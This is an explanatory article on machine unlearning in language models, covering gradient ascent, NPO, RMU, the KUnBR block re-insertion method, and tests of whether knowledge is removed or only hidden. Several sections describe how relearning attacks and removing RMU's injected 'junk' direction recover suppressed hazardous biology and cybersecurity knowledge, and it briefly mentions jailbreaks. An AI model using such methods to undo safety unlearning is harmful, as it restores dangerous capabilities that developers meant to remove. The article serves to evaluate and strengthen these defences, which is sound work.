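# Re-inserting and re-training model blocks to deepen unlearning in language models

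## How a language model is trained to forget

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose chosen knowledge while keeping its other abilities. Language models often only appear to forget, since a little further training can bring the facts back. Block re-insertion, one proposed remedy, takes groups of layers out of the unlearned model, trains them further inside the untouched original, and then returns them. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) published the main version, KUnBR, in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*. Most of its components predate it and are common to nearly all research on unlearning.

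### What unlearning is for

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. It memorises some of the huge amount of web text it trains on, including private information. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) cite the chatbot Iruda, which drew a lawsuit in 2021 after it produced the exact home addresses and bank account numbers of real people. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a right to have their personal data erased. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) give that right as one motive for unlearning and copyright as another, citing the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over its articles.

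Unlearning can also target dangerous knowledge. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, but a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around the refusal, can still draw the information out. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a model without the knowledge stays safer even after a jailbreak. Their benchmark uses 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, computer security and chemistry. Removing such knowledge is harder than meeting a privacy request because nobody can list every sentence to delete, so the training has to remove a whole subject using a limited sample of it.

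Ideally, unlearning is exact, which *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and Stone, 2022) defines as producing models that follow the same distribution as models trained from scratch without the unwanted data. By that standard, it is a mistake to make a model as wrong as possible about the removed material, because an observer can infer from its conspicuous ignorance that it was once trained on that material.

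Retraining from scratch meets the definition automatically, but almost nobody can afford it. *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* (2024) acknowledges that full retraining guarantees success but rules it out for language models because it takes too much time and too many resources. Jang and colleagues point out that a company honouring erasure requests would also have to retrain for each new request. To remove hazardous knowledge, the developer would first have to filter the entire pretraining corpus, which Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, call impractical given how large these corpora now are. So researchers instead adjust the finished model's weights with a short round of extra training.

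That round uses two sets of examples. The forget set contains examples of the knowledge to be removed, and the retain set contains examples that protect everything else. Formally, the retain set is all the remaining training data, but in practice researchers use a small stand-in. The setup in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) is typical. It uses papers and documents supplied with WMDP as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set, and it checks general capability by measuring accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Li and colleagues had also collected retain sets of harmless text on biology and computer security, but they didn't use them because their method worked better when the forget and retain sets had little in common. Retain text too similar to the hazardous material risked teaching that material back to the model.

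### Layers, hidden states and freezing

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same internal design. Llama 3 8B, a model that recurs in unlearning experiments, has 32 of them. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and each layer reads the hidden state and adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $l$ computes

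$$a_l = h_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attention}_l(h_{l-1}), \qquad h_l = a_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(a_l).$$

The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part works on each position separately. Guo and colleagues rely on earlier research that treats the MLPs as the model's memory units. Each layer adds to the hidden state without overwriting it, so an early layer's contribution remains unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

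Training changes the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the attention and MLP parts. Freezing a layer leaves its weights out of the update. A frozen layer still processes text as before, and the training signal still passes back through it to any earlier unfrozen layers. Deeb and Roger used freezing to control where a model stored new facts. They froze the second half of its layers while teaching it invented birthdays, so the facts could only go into the first half.

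### The loss and its gradient

For a question $x$ with answer $y$, the usual loss is the negative log-probability that the model gives the answer:

$$L(x, y; \theta) = -\log p(y \mid x; \theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. An answer that the model gives with probability 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01, and one at probability 0.25 has a loss of about 1.39. For a longer answer the losses of the single tokens add up.

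The gradient of the loss tells the training procedure which way to move each weight, and how strongly. It starts at the logits. Write $z_y$ for the answer's logit and $z_k$ for the logit of any token $k$. The loss is then

$$L = \log \sum_k e^{z_k} - z_y .$$

Differentiating with respect to $z_y$ gives $p$ from the first term and $-1$ from the second, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = p - 1,$$

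which has size $1 - p$. At $p = 0.99$ that is 0.01. At $p = 0.25$, the level of blind guessing on a question with four options, it is 0.75, or 75 times as much. The gradients at all the other logits add up to the same $1 - p$, so the entire signal that travels back into the layers is faint when the model is nearly certain. In ordinary training this is sensible, as there is little left to learn. For unlearning it is awkward, because the facts a model knows best are the ones on which the first steps have least grip.

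### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

The simplest way to unlearn is to run training backwards on the forget set. Gradient ascent moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta \nabla_\theta L_{\text{forget}}(\theta_t),$$

with $\eta$ the step size. Jang and colleagues applied it to GPT-Neo models of up to 2.7 billion parameters and reported little or no loss of general capability, with gains on some benchmarks.

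Gradient ascent did much worse in later tests. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tested it on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, the model came closest to a properly retrained one at the sixth gradient step and then deteriorated drastically. With larger forget sets it never came acceptably close. Zhang and colleagues call this deterioration catastrophic collapse, and the factor $1 - p$ explains much of it. As the answer's probability falls, the factor rises towards 1 and stays there, so training keeps pushing the probability down at full strength long after the model has stopped giving the answer. The loss has no upper limit at which the process would stop. Stopping early helps, but Zhang and colleagues found no discernible pattern in when to stop.

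The two sets of findings are compatible. Jang and colleagues removed small batches of memorised passages with a few updates, and they also saw substantial damage when they tried to make the model forget many passages at once.

Gradient difference adds a counterweight. It raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set in the same step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\left(\alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{retain}}(\theta_t) - \nabla_\theta L_{\text{forget}}(\theta_t)\right).$$

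When the retain coefficient $\alpha$ is 0, the rule is plain gradient ascent. Larger values better protect everything outside the forget set. Deeb and Roger credit the method to Liu, Liu and Stone, and KUnBR uses it for all of its training.

### RMU, random incorrect answers and NPO

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), introduced by Li and colleagues, acts on a model's hidden states rather than its answers. On forget-set text, it pushes the hidden state at one chosen layer towards a fixed random vector. On retain-set text, it penalises any departure from the original model's hidden state. Li and colleagues update only the chosen layer and the two before it. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still counts RMU among the most widely used unlearning methods.

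Random incorrect answers, one of the methods Deeb and Roger compare, trains the model to predict text, as in ordinary training, but uses false statements. These come from multiple-choice questions, with every wrong option rewritten as a statement. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, so the model would be trained to predict a statement that it was founded in 1949.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) goes back to pushing down the probability of the forget-set answer, but with a brake. Zhang and colleagues derived it from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, by keeping only the worse answer. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight

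$$W = \frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + p_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the answer's probability in the original model and $\beta$ is a setting that controls how sharply the brake comes on.

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes unlikely. For a one-token answer that begins at probability 0.99, with $\beta = 1$, the push on the answer's logit develops like this:

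| Probability of the answer | Gradient ascent, $1 - p$ | NPO weight, $W$ | NPO, $W(1 - p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO) start equally slowly on a well-known fact, but they differ late in training. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple logistic model, the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

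Guo and colleagues use RMU and NPO as baselines for KUnBR, but the formulas in their appendix differ from the original ones. The RMU formula omits the random target and the retain term. Minimising the NPO formula as printed, with the forget-set answer as $y$, would make that answer more likely. These may be mistakes in the write-up and not in the code, but they are a reason for some caution about the baseline scores.

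### Why forgetting costs general capability

A language model uses the same weights for many facts and skills. The weights that help it recall how a virus spreads also help it with ordinary biology and with English in general. Changing them to make it forget how the virus spreads is therefore likely to disrupt its other abilities.

The update rules make this concrete. Let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the loss on the forget set and the retain set. One small step of gradient ascent changes the retain loss by roughly $\eta\, g_f \cdot g_r$. If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, as they will when the sets draw on the same skills, that number is positive and the model gets worse at what it should keep. Under gradient difference the changes are approximately

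$$\Delta L_{\text{retain}} \approx \eta\left(g_f \cdot g_r - \alpha \lVert g_r \rVert^2\right), \qquad \Delta L_{\text{forget}} \approx \eta\left(\lVert g_f \rVert^2 - \alpha\, g_f \cdot g_r\right).$$

A larger retain coefficient $\alpha$ helps the model keep what it should retain, but limits forgetting where the retain and forget gradients overlap. Some value of $\alpha$ will achieve both aims unless the gradients point in exactly the same direction, though the range of such values narrows as they align. The survey by Ren, Xing and colleagues describes attempts to reduce this conflict directly, for instance by scaling both gradients to the same length before subtracting one from the other.

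How much general ability a model loses in unlearning depends heavily on the method. Li and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B, which answered 63.7% of the WMDP biology questions and 58.1% of MMLU correctly. LLMU, an unlearning method based on gradient ascent, lowered the biology score only to 59.5%, while MMLU fell to 44.7% and the model's conversation score dropped from 7.33 to 1.00. RMU lowered the biology score to 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and left MMLU at 57.1%.

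That last average hides the fact that the model also lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which are harmless but closely related to the hazardous subjects. Li and colleagues attribute this to the retain set, since a model cannot learn from general Wikipedia text where the dangerous part of virology begins. The retain loss protects only what the retain set contains, and Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025) warn in *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning* that these sets are usually too small for the protection to generalise well.

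Preserving a model's general capability can also improve forgetting, up to a point. When Zhang and colleagues added a retain loss to NPO and raised its weight from 0 to 2, both improved. Forgetting worsened only as the weight rose further towards 5. They measured forgetting by similarity to a retrained model, which answers questions about unknown authors fluently but wrongly. A model that produces gibberish also scores badly on this measure, so some protection of its language helps.

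Nearly any method can make a model forget more if it is allowed to do more damage to the model's other capabilities, so a forgetting score means little without a capability score. To account for this, Deeb and Roger tuned each method in their main comparison so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5% of its original value.

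## Testing whether knowledge was removed or hidden

An unlearned model may get a forget-set question wrong because the fact is gone from its weights, or because training has stopped it from using a fact that is still there. Forget accuracy can be the same in both cases. Deeb and Roger designed a test to tell them apart, and Guo and colleagues rely on it for their main evidence that KUnBR produces deeper unlearning than other methods.

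### What counts as removal

Deeb and Roger define a fact as removed if nobody could tell from the model's weights after unlearning which version of the fact it had learned. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and the model had learned 1949. If unlearning removes the founding year, the final weights in the two cases should differ only by chance, because training is partly random.

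Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original training and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete when

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The definition suits only answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge. A model with no record of the founding year could still rule out the Middle Ages, but it could not choose between 1948 and 1949.

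Several weaker results can pass for removal:

- **Refusal:** The model declines to answer but still has the fact. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that models trained to refuse gave up their knowledge under further training far more readily than unlearned ones.
- **Suppression:** The model no longer produces the answer, though some of its layers still encode it. A model that reliably avoids 1948 also fails the definition, because its avoidance gives the year away.
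- **Slower relearning:** The fact takes more training to bring back. Deeb and Roger tried their test on RepNoise, a method that adds noise to harmful hidden states to resist fine-tuning. After a wide search over training settings, they reached the same accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require removing information completely if what remains is hard enough to reach. They still ask for a stricter standard because researchers have tended to overestimate that difficulty.

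### How the relearning test works

Nobody can compute mutual information directly for billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They start with independent facts, so someone who knew all but one could not work out the last. They split the facts at random into two groups, T and V, and make the model unlearn both. The attacker then fine-tunes the unlearned model on T and measures its accuracy on V. They call this retraining on T (RTT).

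Because the facts are independent, training on T should not teach the model anything about V. But if the unlearning procedure, which acted on both groups, gave the model a general tendency to avoid such questions, training it to answer questions about T should weaken that tendency for V as well. Any facts in V that the model can recall again after this training were therefore still in its weights after unlearning.

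High accuracy on V is strong evidence of hidden knowledge. For questions with four equally likely answers, a standard result called Fano's inequality gives the least information that could explain it. If the attacker is wrong with probability $e$, the weights and T together carry at least

$$2 - h(e) - e \log_2 3 \ \text{ bits}, \qquad h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e),$$

about each answer, on average, out of the 2 bits that would settle it. At 25% accuracy the bound is zero, and at 60% it is about 0.4 bits.

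Low accuracy on V is weaker evidence, because it shows only that this attack failed. The test succeeded on a model that Deeb and Roger built to hide facts in its upper half, but they warn that it could miss facts hidden separately in different layers.

### The four datasets

| Dataset | Facts to forget | Where the model learned them | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining | Educational web text |
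| MMLU | Exam questions from five groups of subjects | Pretraining | Five other groups of subjects |
| WMDP-Deduped | WMDP questions on biology and computer security, without near-duplicates | Pretraining | Educational web text |
| Random Birthdays | Random names with random birth years | Fine-tuning | MMLU questions |

Each dataset has five splits of 157 questions. Four splits (628 questions) form T, and the fifth is V. Random guessing again gives 25% accuracy. Deeb and Roger unlearn on plain sentences that GPT-4o wrote from the questions, but they retrain and measure accuracy on the multiple-choice versions. Suppressing the knowledge in only one format therefore does little to improve a method's score.

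Making the questions independent of each other took the most work for WMDP, where some questions repeat each other and others share a template. Filtering by keywords and text similarity left 785 of the 3,260 questions on biology and computer security. Guo and colleagues give the size of this filtered set, WMDP-Deduped, as 3,668, but that is the size of the full benchmark, which includes 408 chemistry questions.

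Random Birthdays allows a direct check of independence, because a model can't know the birthdays unless it has been trained on them. When Deeb and Roger ran the test on a model that had never seen the birthdays, the highest accuracy they got was 31.2%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the excess is probably luck, because they tried six learning rates, measured accuracy after each of six passes through T, and kept the best result.

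### What came back

Deeb and Roger compared RMU, gradient difference and training on random incorrect answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. They report a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining. Every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% on the three datasets of pretrained knowledge, which means most of the knowledge was still in the weights.

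These results come from the comparison that limited the loss of retain accuracy to 5%. To check whether this limit had kept the methods from forgetting properly, Deeb and Roger repeated the experiment with allowed losses of 10%, 30% and 100%. In one series on Years, they strengthened RMU until retain accuracy had dropped to 25%, and forget accuracy was still high after the test. Even when the training included no retain loss term, the forgotten facts often came back.

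Random Birthdays gave a different result. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and random incorrect answers stayed below 35%, close to the score of the model that had never seen the birthdays. An earlier version of the dataset accidentally gave a few names more than one birthday, and the test did recover the information there. Deeb and Roger found the mistake after a reviewer asked about duplicate names.

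Some researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes to a model, which are easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks that first teach a model invented facts will make unlearning look more durable than it would be for pretrained knowledge. One dataset is weak evidence for this, and Yoon and colleagues were able to recover fine-tuned facts too, namely the names of invented authors from TOFU, after unlearning with gradient ascent and NPO.

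### Recovery as a ratio and as a difference

Guo and colleagues also report a score for recovery, and in one place they call it a recovery rate, but they calculate it differently. Write $A_{\text{unlearn}}$ for accuracy on the forgotten questions after unlearning and $A_{\text{RTT}}$ for accuracy after the relearning test. The two measures are

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{A_{\text{RTT}}(\text{unlearned model})}{A_{\text{RTT}}(\text{original model})}, \qquad \text{recovery difference} = A_{\text{RTT}} - A_{\text{unlearn}}.$$

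They can rank methods in opposite orders. Suppose the original model scores 65% with or without retraining on T, and consider three imaginary methods:

| Method | After unlearning | After the test | Difference | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets a good deal | 27% | 45% | 18 points | 69% |
| Forgets very little | 60% | 64% | 4 points | 98% |
| Teaches the model to avoid the right option | 15% | 27% | 12 points | 42% |

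The method that forgets very little ranks best by the difference, because it removed almost no knowledge that could return. The method that teaches avoidance looks three times worse, although its model ends up scoring close to random guessing.

The first problem occurs in the KUnBR experiments. On MMLU questions, the accuracy of the Zephyr model unlearned with RMU rose from 47.8% to 54.8%, the original model's level. This 7-point difference was still the smallest of any method compared. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that RMU scored well because it had forgotten little.

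The rate also has a weakness, which is that a model that only guesses scores above zero. In the example, such a model has a rate of 25/65, or 38%. A rate of 88% corresponds to an accuracy of 57%, which is about 80% of the way from guessing to the original score. The safest figure to compare is the accuracy after the test, alongside chance and the original model's accuracy.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, also call the difference hard to interpret when models start from different accuracies. In their results on WMDP's computer security questions, adding their technique to a strong baseline cut the difference from 17.0 to 5.7 points. About half of that reduction came from a lower score after the test, and the rest came from a higher score before it. When they compared versions with nearly equal forget accuracy, the technique still lowered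 accuracy after the test, from 38.9% to 32.6%.

### The sampling error

Each accuracy on V is the share of right answers among $n$ questions, so it depends partly on which questions happen to be in V. If the true accuracy is $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. This is largest at $p = 1/2$, so the 95% margin is at most

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{4n}} .$$

Deeb and Roger ran each test twice, with a different split as V each time, and averaged the results, which gives $n = 314$ and a margin of 5.5 points. (The last line of their derivation omits the factor 1.96, but their result includes it.) A single run has $n = 157$ and a margin of 7.8 points.

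Guo and colleagues use the same split ratios but do not state how many runs they made. Nearly every accuracy in their main comparison equals a whole number of correct answers out of 157 or 158 questions, which suggests a single run. The larger margin is therefore safer to apply to KUnBR.

The difference between two methods' scores is less certain than either score. If the errors are independent, the margin of error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, to 7.8 points for pooled runs and 11.1 for single runs. Methods tested on the same questions tend to have correlated errors, which usually makes the real margin smaller, but calculating it requires each method's answer to every question. None of these margins accounts for random variation in training or the effect of selecting the best of many scores.

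Some later tests are much smaller. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that after a model relearned two of five forgotten topics, it correctly answered 9 of 60 questions on the other three (15%, with a margin of error of about 9 points). Xiao and colleagues held out a fifth of their 144 biology questions, or about 29. They reduced noise by averaging the probability the model gave each right answer instead of counting correct choices, but 29 questions are still a small sample of a subject.

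### When relearning teaches, and when it fails to revive

The test assumes that training on T doesn't teach the model about V, which is false for some datasets. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), Feng, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly. The model had no memory of these authors to recover, so the training must have taught it something that helped.

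Giving the same training to a model that never knew the facts helps show whether the training recovers hidden knowledge or teaches it anew. Deeb and Roger ran this control on Random Birthdays. It is much harder to run for pretrained knowledge, because the original Llama 3 has already seen the facts. For Years, MMLU and WMDP-Deduped, they rely on how they chose and filtered the questions to argue that the facts used in retraining don't help a model infer the facts being tested.

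Many researchers skip the split and retrain on the very facts the model is supposed to have forgotten. *BLADE* (2026) and *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) both include such tests. These tests show how quickly the knowledge returns when the model is trained on it again, which helps in judging how much effort an attack would take. But a model that had lost the facts would also learn them from this training, so a high score afterwards does not show that they were hidden.

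Both the form and content of the retraining text affect how much forgotten knowledge returns. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, found that more facts return when the new text overlaps more with the forgotten data. Yoon and colleagues noticed that BLUR's more relevant texts also came in larger sets, so the model trained on them for more steps. With equal numbers of steps, most of the advantage of the more relevant texts disappeared.

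They then made models forget the full names of TOFU authors and tried two ways of bringing the names back. Questions that asked for other authors' full names worked better than questions about the same authors' birthplaces or jobs. They argue that this happened because unlearning had mostly suppressed the standard phrasing of the answers, and any text with that phrasing restored it. The relearning test is good at exposing hidden knowledge because its T and V share their phrasing.

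Retraining on forget-set data is less informative about what ordinary fine-tuning would do. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared such retraining with fine-tuning on unrelated tasks such as school mathematics. NPO resisted retraining better than RMU did, but RMU resisted the unrelated fine-tuning better when measured by multiple-choice accuracy.

The scoring method also changes the result. Feng and colleagues retrained models that had unlearned WMDP's biology questions. Accuracy tended to return to its original level when they scored the letter the model chose, but it did not recover in the same way when they scored the probability of the answer's text, especially after NPO. A model may thus relearn how to pick the right option without being able to state the fact again.

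A low score after relearning can also mean that the model no longer works. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, put Yi-6B through 100 successive rounds of gradient ascent. At a high learning rate, forget accuracy fell from 78.9% to zero and reached only 2.1% after retraining on the forget set. Retain accuracy fell from 65.5% to zero and recovered only to 1.8%. At one-sixth of that learning rate, both scores also collapsed, but retraining restored them to about their original levels. Xu and colleagues therefore count a permanent loss as forgetting only if it is confined to the forget set.

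Checking whether unlearning damaged knowledge the model should keep requires retain questions close to the forgotten subject. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measured a model's perplexity after using RMU to unlearn WMDP's subjects. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. It did not change on Wikipedia text, but it rose about a hundredfold on harmless text about biology and computer security.

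## Cover layers: the idea that a few layers do the hiding

The relearning test shows that unlearned models often still hold the knowledge, but it doesn't show which layers hold it or what keeps it out of the answers. Guo and colleagues propose that unlearning modifies a few layers, which then suppress knowledge that the rest of the model still has. They call these cover layers. Their case for block re-insertion depends on three claims:

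- Unlearning changes mainly a small subset of the layers.
- The other layers keep the knowledge.
- Relearning works easily because it only has to undo the changes in that subset.

Xu and colleagues give the idea some support. In their analysis, small weight changes near the logits can ruin a model's scores while its internal features stay intact. But easy relearning is not in itself evidence of cover layers, because fine-tuning can update every layer at once and so might reverse a small change to all of them as easily as a large change to a few.

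Guo and colleagues cite *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zou and colleagues, 2024) for the claim that only a few layers change, and give no layer-by-layer measurements of their own.

### Restoring an unlearned model piece by piece

Hong and colleagues start from a more detailed picture of the MLP. If $x$ is the hidden state that enters it, its output is

$$M = m\,W_V, \qquad m = f(W_K\,x),$$

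where $W_K$ and $W_V$ are weight matrices and $f$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Each row of $W_V$ is a value vector, a pattern that pushes the model towards certain tokens. The matching number in $m$, called a coefficient, sets how strongly the MLP adds that pattern to the hidden state. On this view the value vectors store facts, and the coefficients control which of them the model retrieves.

Unlearning could therefore work by changing the value vectors, the coefficients or the attention parts that carry information between positions. To find out which, Hong and colleagues unlearned ten well-known concepts in each of two 32-layer models. The concepts included Harry Potter and Star Wars for LLaMA2-7B-chat, and eBay and the Olympic Games for OLMo-7B. For each concept, they trained on 6,000 passages from OLMo's pretraining data or a public replica of LLaMA's, using two methods, gradient difference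 and direct preference optimization (DPO). Their version of gradient difference keeps the model's outputs on reference text close to the original model's, whereas KUnBR uses an ordinary retain loss.

They then restored one kind of component at a time to its original state, in windows of five consecutive layers. On ten questions per concept, they compared the logits for the next 30 tokens with those of the original model. Their recovery score is

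$$1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the restored model's logits}}{\text{squared error of the unlearned model's logits}},$$

so 0 means that restoring the component did not help, and 1 means that it brought back the original output exactly.

| Component restored | Recovery score |
|---|---|
| Value vectors, any layers | Below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, middle and late layers | Above 0.3 |
| MLP coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
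| Coefficients and attention outputs together | Above 0.9 at the peak |

Restoring the attention output in one layer also changes the coefficients in later layers, so Hong and colleagues ran a stricter test that held the other components at their unlearned values. Restoring attention alone then recovered only about 0.08 in LLaMA and 0.2 in OLMo, while restoring the coefficients of the last three layers still recovered 0.8 or more. They conclude that these methods leave the stored facts unchanged and alter how the model retrieves them, mainly through the coefficients of the final layers.

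They expected such a change to affect other knowledge too, and tested this with four unlearning methods and 50 unrelated questions. As the answers about the target concepts moved away from the originals, the answers to the unrelated questions did too.

The tiny score for value vectors is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model multiplies each value vector by its coefficient. If unlearning has pushed a coefficient close to zero, restoring the value vector adds almost nothing, even if unlearning had altered it. The result for coefficients is more informative because, with the original coefficients in place, the unlearned model's value vectors produced nearly the original output. Unlearning therefore can't have changed those vectors much in ways that affected that output.

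### Why the late coefficients don't locate the change

A layer's coefficients depend on its own weights and on the hidden state that reaches it, which every earlier layer has helped to build. Write $x$ and $W_K$ for the original model and $x'$ and $W_K'$ for the unlearned one. The difference in coefficients splits into two parts:

$$m - m' = \underbrace{f(W_K x) - f(W_K x')}_{\text{changes in earlier layers}} + \underbrace{f(W_K x') - f(W_K' x')}_{\text{changes in this layer's weights}} .$$

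Restoring $m$ removes both parts together. If unlearning had altered only layers 5 to 10, the final layers would still receive a different hidden state and compute different coefficients, and restoring the original coefficients could still repair the answer. Hong and colleagues therefore found where the effect of unlearning reaches the output. Guo and colleagues interpret the result as showing which layers unlearning modified, but the experiment did not measure that.

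The original model's late coefficients may also contain the answer. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU's invented authors and made a comparison model that never saw 5% of them. They ran the comparison model on questions about the missing authors and, at one layer, replaced its hidden state with the fully trained model's. This raised the share of answer tokens it predicted correctly from 61% to 100%. The share was already 61% without the replacement because much of the wording is predictable.

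The comparison model's later layers could not have stored facts about authors it had never seen. They only turned an already complete answer into words. Kim and colleagues moved whole hidden states rather than coefficients, but the original coefficients in Hong and colleagues' experiment might likewise have revived the answer even if unlearning had erased the fact. Ruling this out would require a model that had never learned the concepts, which is hard to get for something as widely discussed as Harry Potter.

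*Where Identity Lives* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, argues that a layer can matter to an answer because it passes on information stored elsewhere, so testing where knowledge is stored requires moving weights. The study transplanted weights from a model fine-tuned on identities into the base model, which lacked them. Transplanting the MLP weights alone restored 79% of what the MLP and attention weights restored together, and transplanting the attention weights alone restored 58%. A similar test for cover layers would put the original weights back into the suspected layers of an unlearned model and check whether the answers returned. Hong and colleagues did this only for the value vectors.

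*Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) plots how much unlearning changes the attention matrices in shallow, middle and final layers, and finds that the changes grow with depth. This fits the idea that late layers do more of the hiding. But the changes increase gradually across the model rather than being confined to a few layers, and the plots leave out the MLPs, where Hong and colleagues found most of the effect.

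Guo and colleagues also report that unlearning worked poorly when they trained only the last two layers, though they give no figures. This counts against any version of the hypothesis that puts the cover right at the output, because training those layers should then have been enough to hide the facts. They infer that effective unlearning has to change deeper or more widely distributed weights.

The hiding may also be done by individual neurons rather than whole layers. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) attributes it to "spurious unlearning neurons", which learn to suppress the target knowledge while leaving it in place. If such neurons are scattered through the model, every layer could contain both hidden knowledge and some of the neurons that hide it, so replacing a few layers would remove only some of those neurons.

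### A model built to have cover layers

Deeb and Roger trained a model in which the upper half certainly hides information stored in the lower half. They froze the upper half and taught the model birthdays until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. Then they froze the lower half instead and ran gradient difference on the upper half, so the weights that held the birthdays did not change during unlearning.

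The retain set contained the birthdays of other invented people, so the model could not succeed by avoiding all birthday questions. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, while accuracy on the retain set was 82%. In the relearning test, forget-set accuracy quickly rose to 83%.

The experiment shows that some layers can hide knowledge stored in others, and that retraining can undo the hiding. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary unlearning, where the changes aren't confined to one half of the model, and Deeb and Roger are unsure how well the result carries over to more natural cases. The cover was also hard to produce. They needed an extensive search over training settings, then several attempts with the best ones, and they had to restrict the loss to the digits of the birth year. The close resemblance between the forget and retain sets may explain some of the difficulty. Still, gradient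 difference did not readily produce this arrangement, even when it was the only way to lower forget accuracy.

The recovery to 83% also shows that a model can finish the relearning test well below its original accuracy without having lost any of the facts. All the knowledge was still in the lower half, yet relearning closed only about four-fifths of the gap between guessing (25%) and the original 98%.

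### RMU

RMU has something like cover layers by design, since it updates only three layers. The other layers' weights never change, so whatever they stored is still there. However, the three updated layers are not near the output. In the version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues released, the effect appears at layer 8 of 32.

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from a 2024 training programme, compares that model with the original Zephyr. On hazardous prompts, the two models' hidden states suddenly diverge at layer 8, where the RMU model's also become much larger. The note attributes this to RMU adding to the hidden state a large random vector, or "junk", that later layers cannot process. This would explain why the model produces gibberish on such prompts.

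If so, removing the junk should bring back the knowledge. The note estimates the junk's direction for biology and computer security separately, by averaging the difference between the two models' hidden states over hazardous prompts in each subject. It then removes both directions from the hidden state at every layer, with no further training. The model became coherent again and regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on WMDP's biology questions and about 45% of what it had lost on the computer security questions. That would put biology accuracy at around 54%, based on Li and colleagues' figures.

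The note calls the remainder deep unlearning because the model still lacked that knowledge after the junk was gone. When asked for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a particular antiviral drug, the original model named one, but the repaired model answered fluently that none was known. Some of this knowledge was probably hidden too, since Deeb and Roger's relearning test recovered most of the lost accuracy on the same released model.

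A footnote suggests a possible cause for the deeper part. RMU's code changes only the output weights of the MLPs, which Hong and colleagues call value vectors. This may have replaced the useful knowledge that some neurons contributed on hazardous prompts with junk. Preliminary checks of this idea were inconclusive. Even so, Hong and colleagues' main conclusion cannot hold for every method. They found value vectors practically unaffected after gradient difference and DPO, but RMU's code alters them directly.

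### Measuring depth by activation patching

Activation patching replaces one of a model's hidden states, as the model runs, with one from another run or another model. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use it to estimate how much of a fact an unlearned model still encodes at each layer. They need three models: a full model trained on everything, a retain model trained without the forget set, and the unlearned model.

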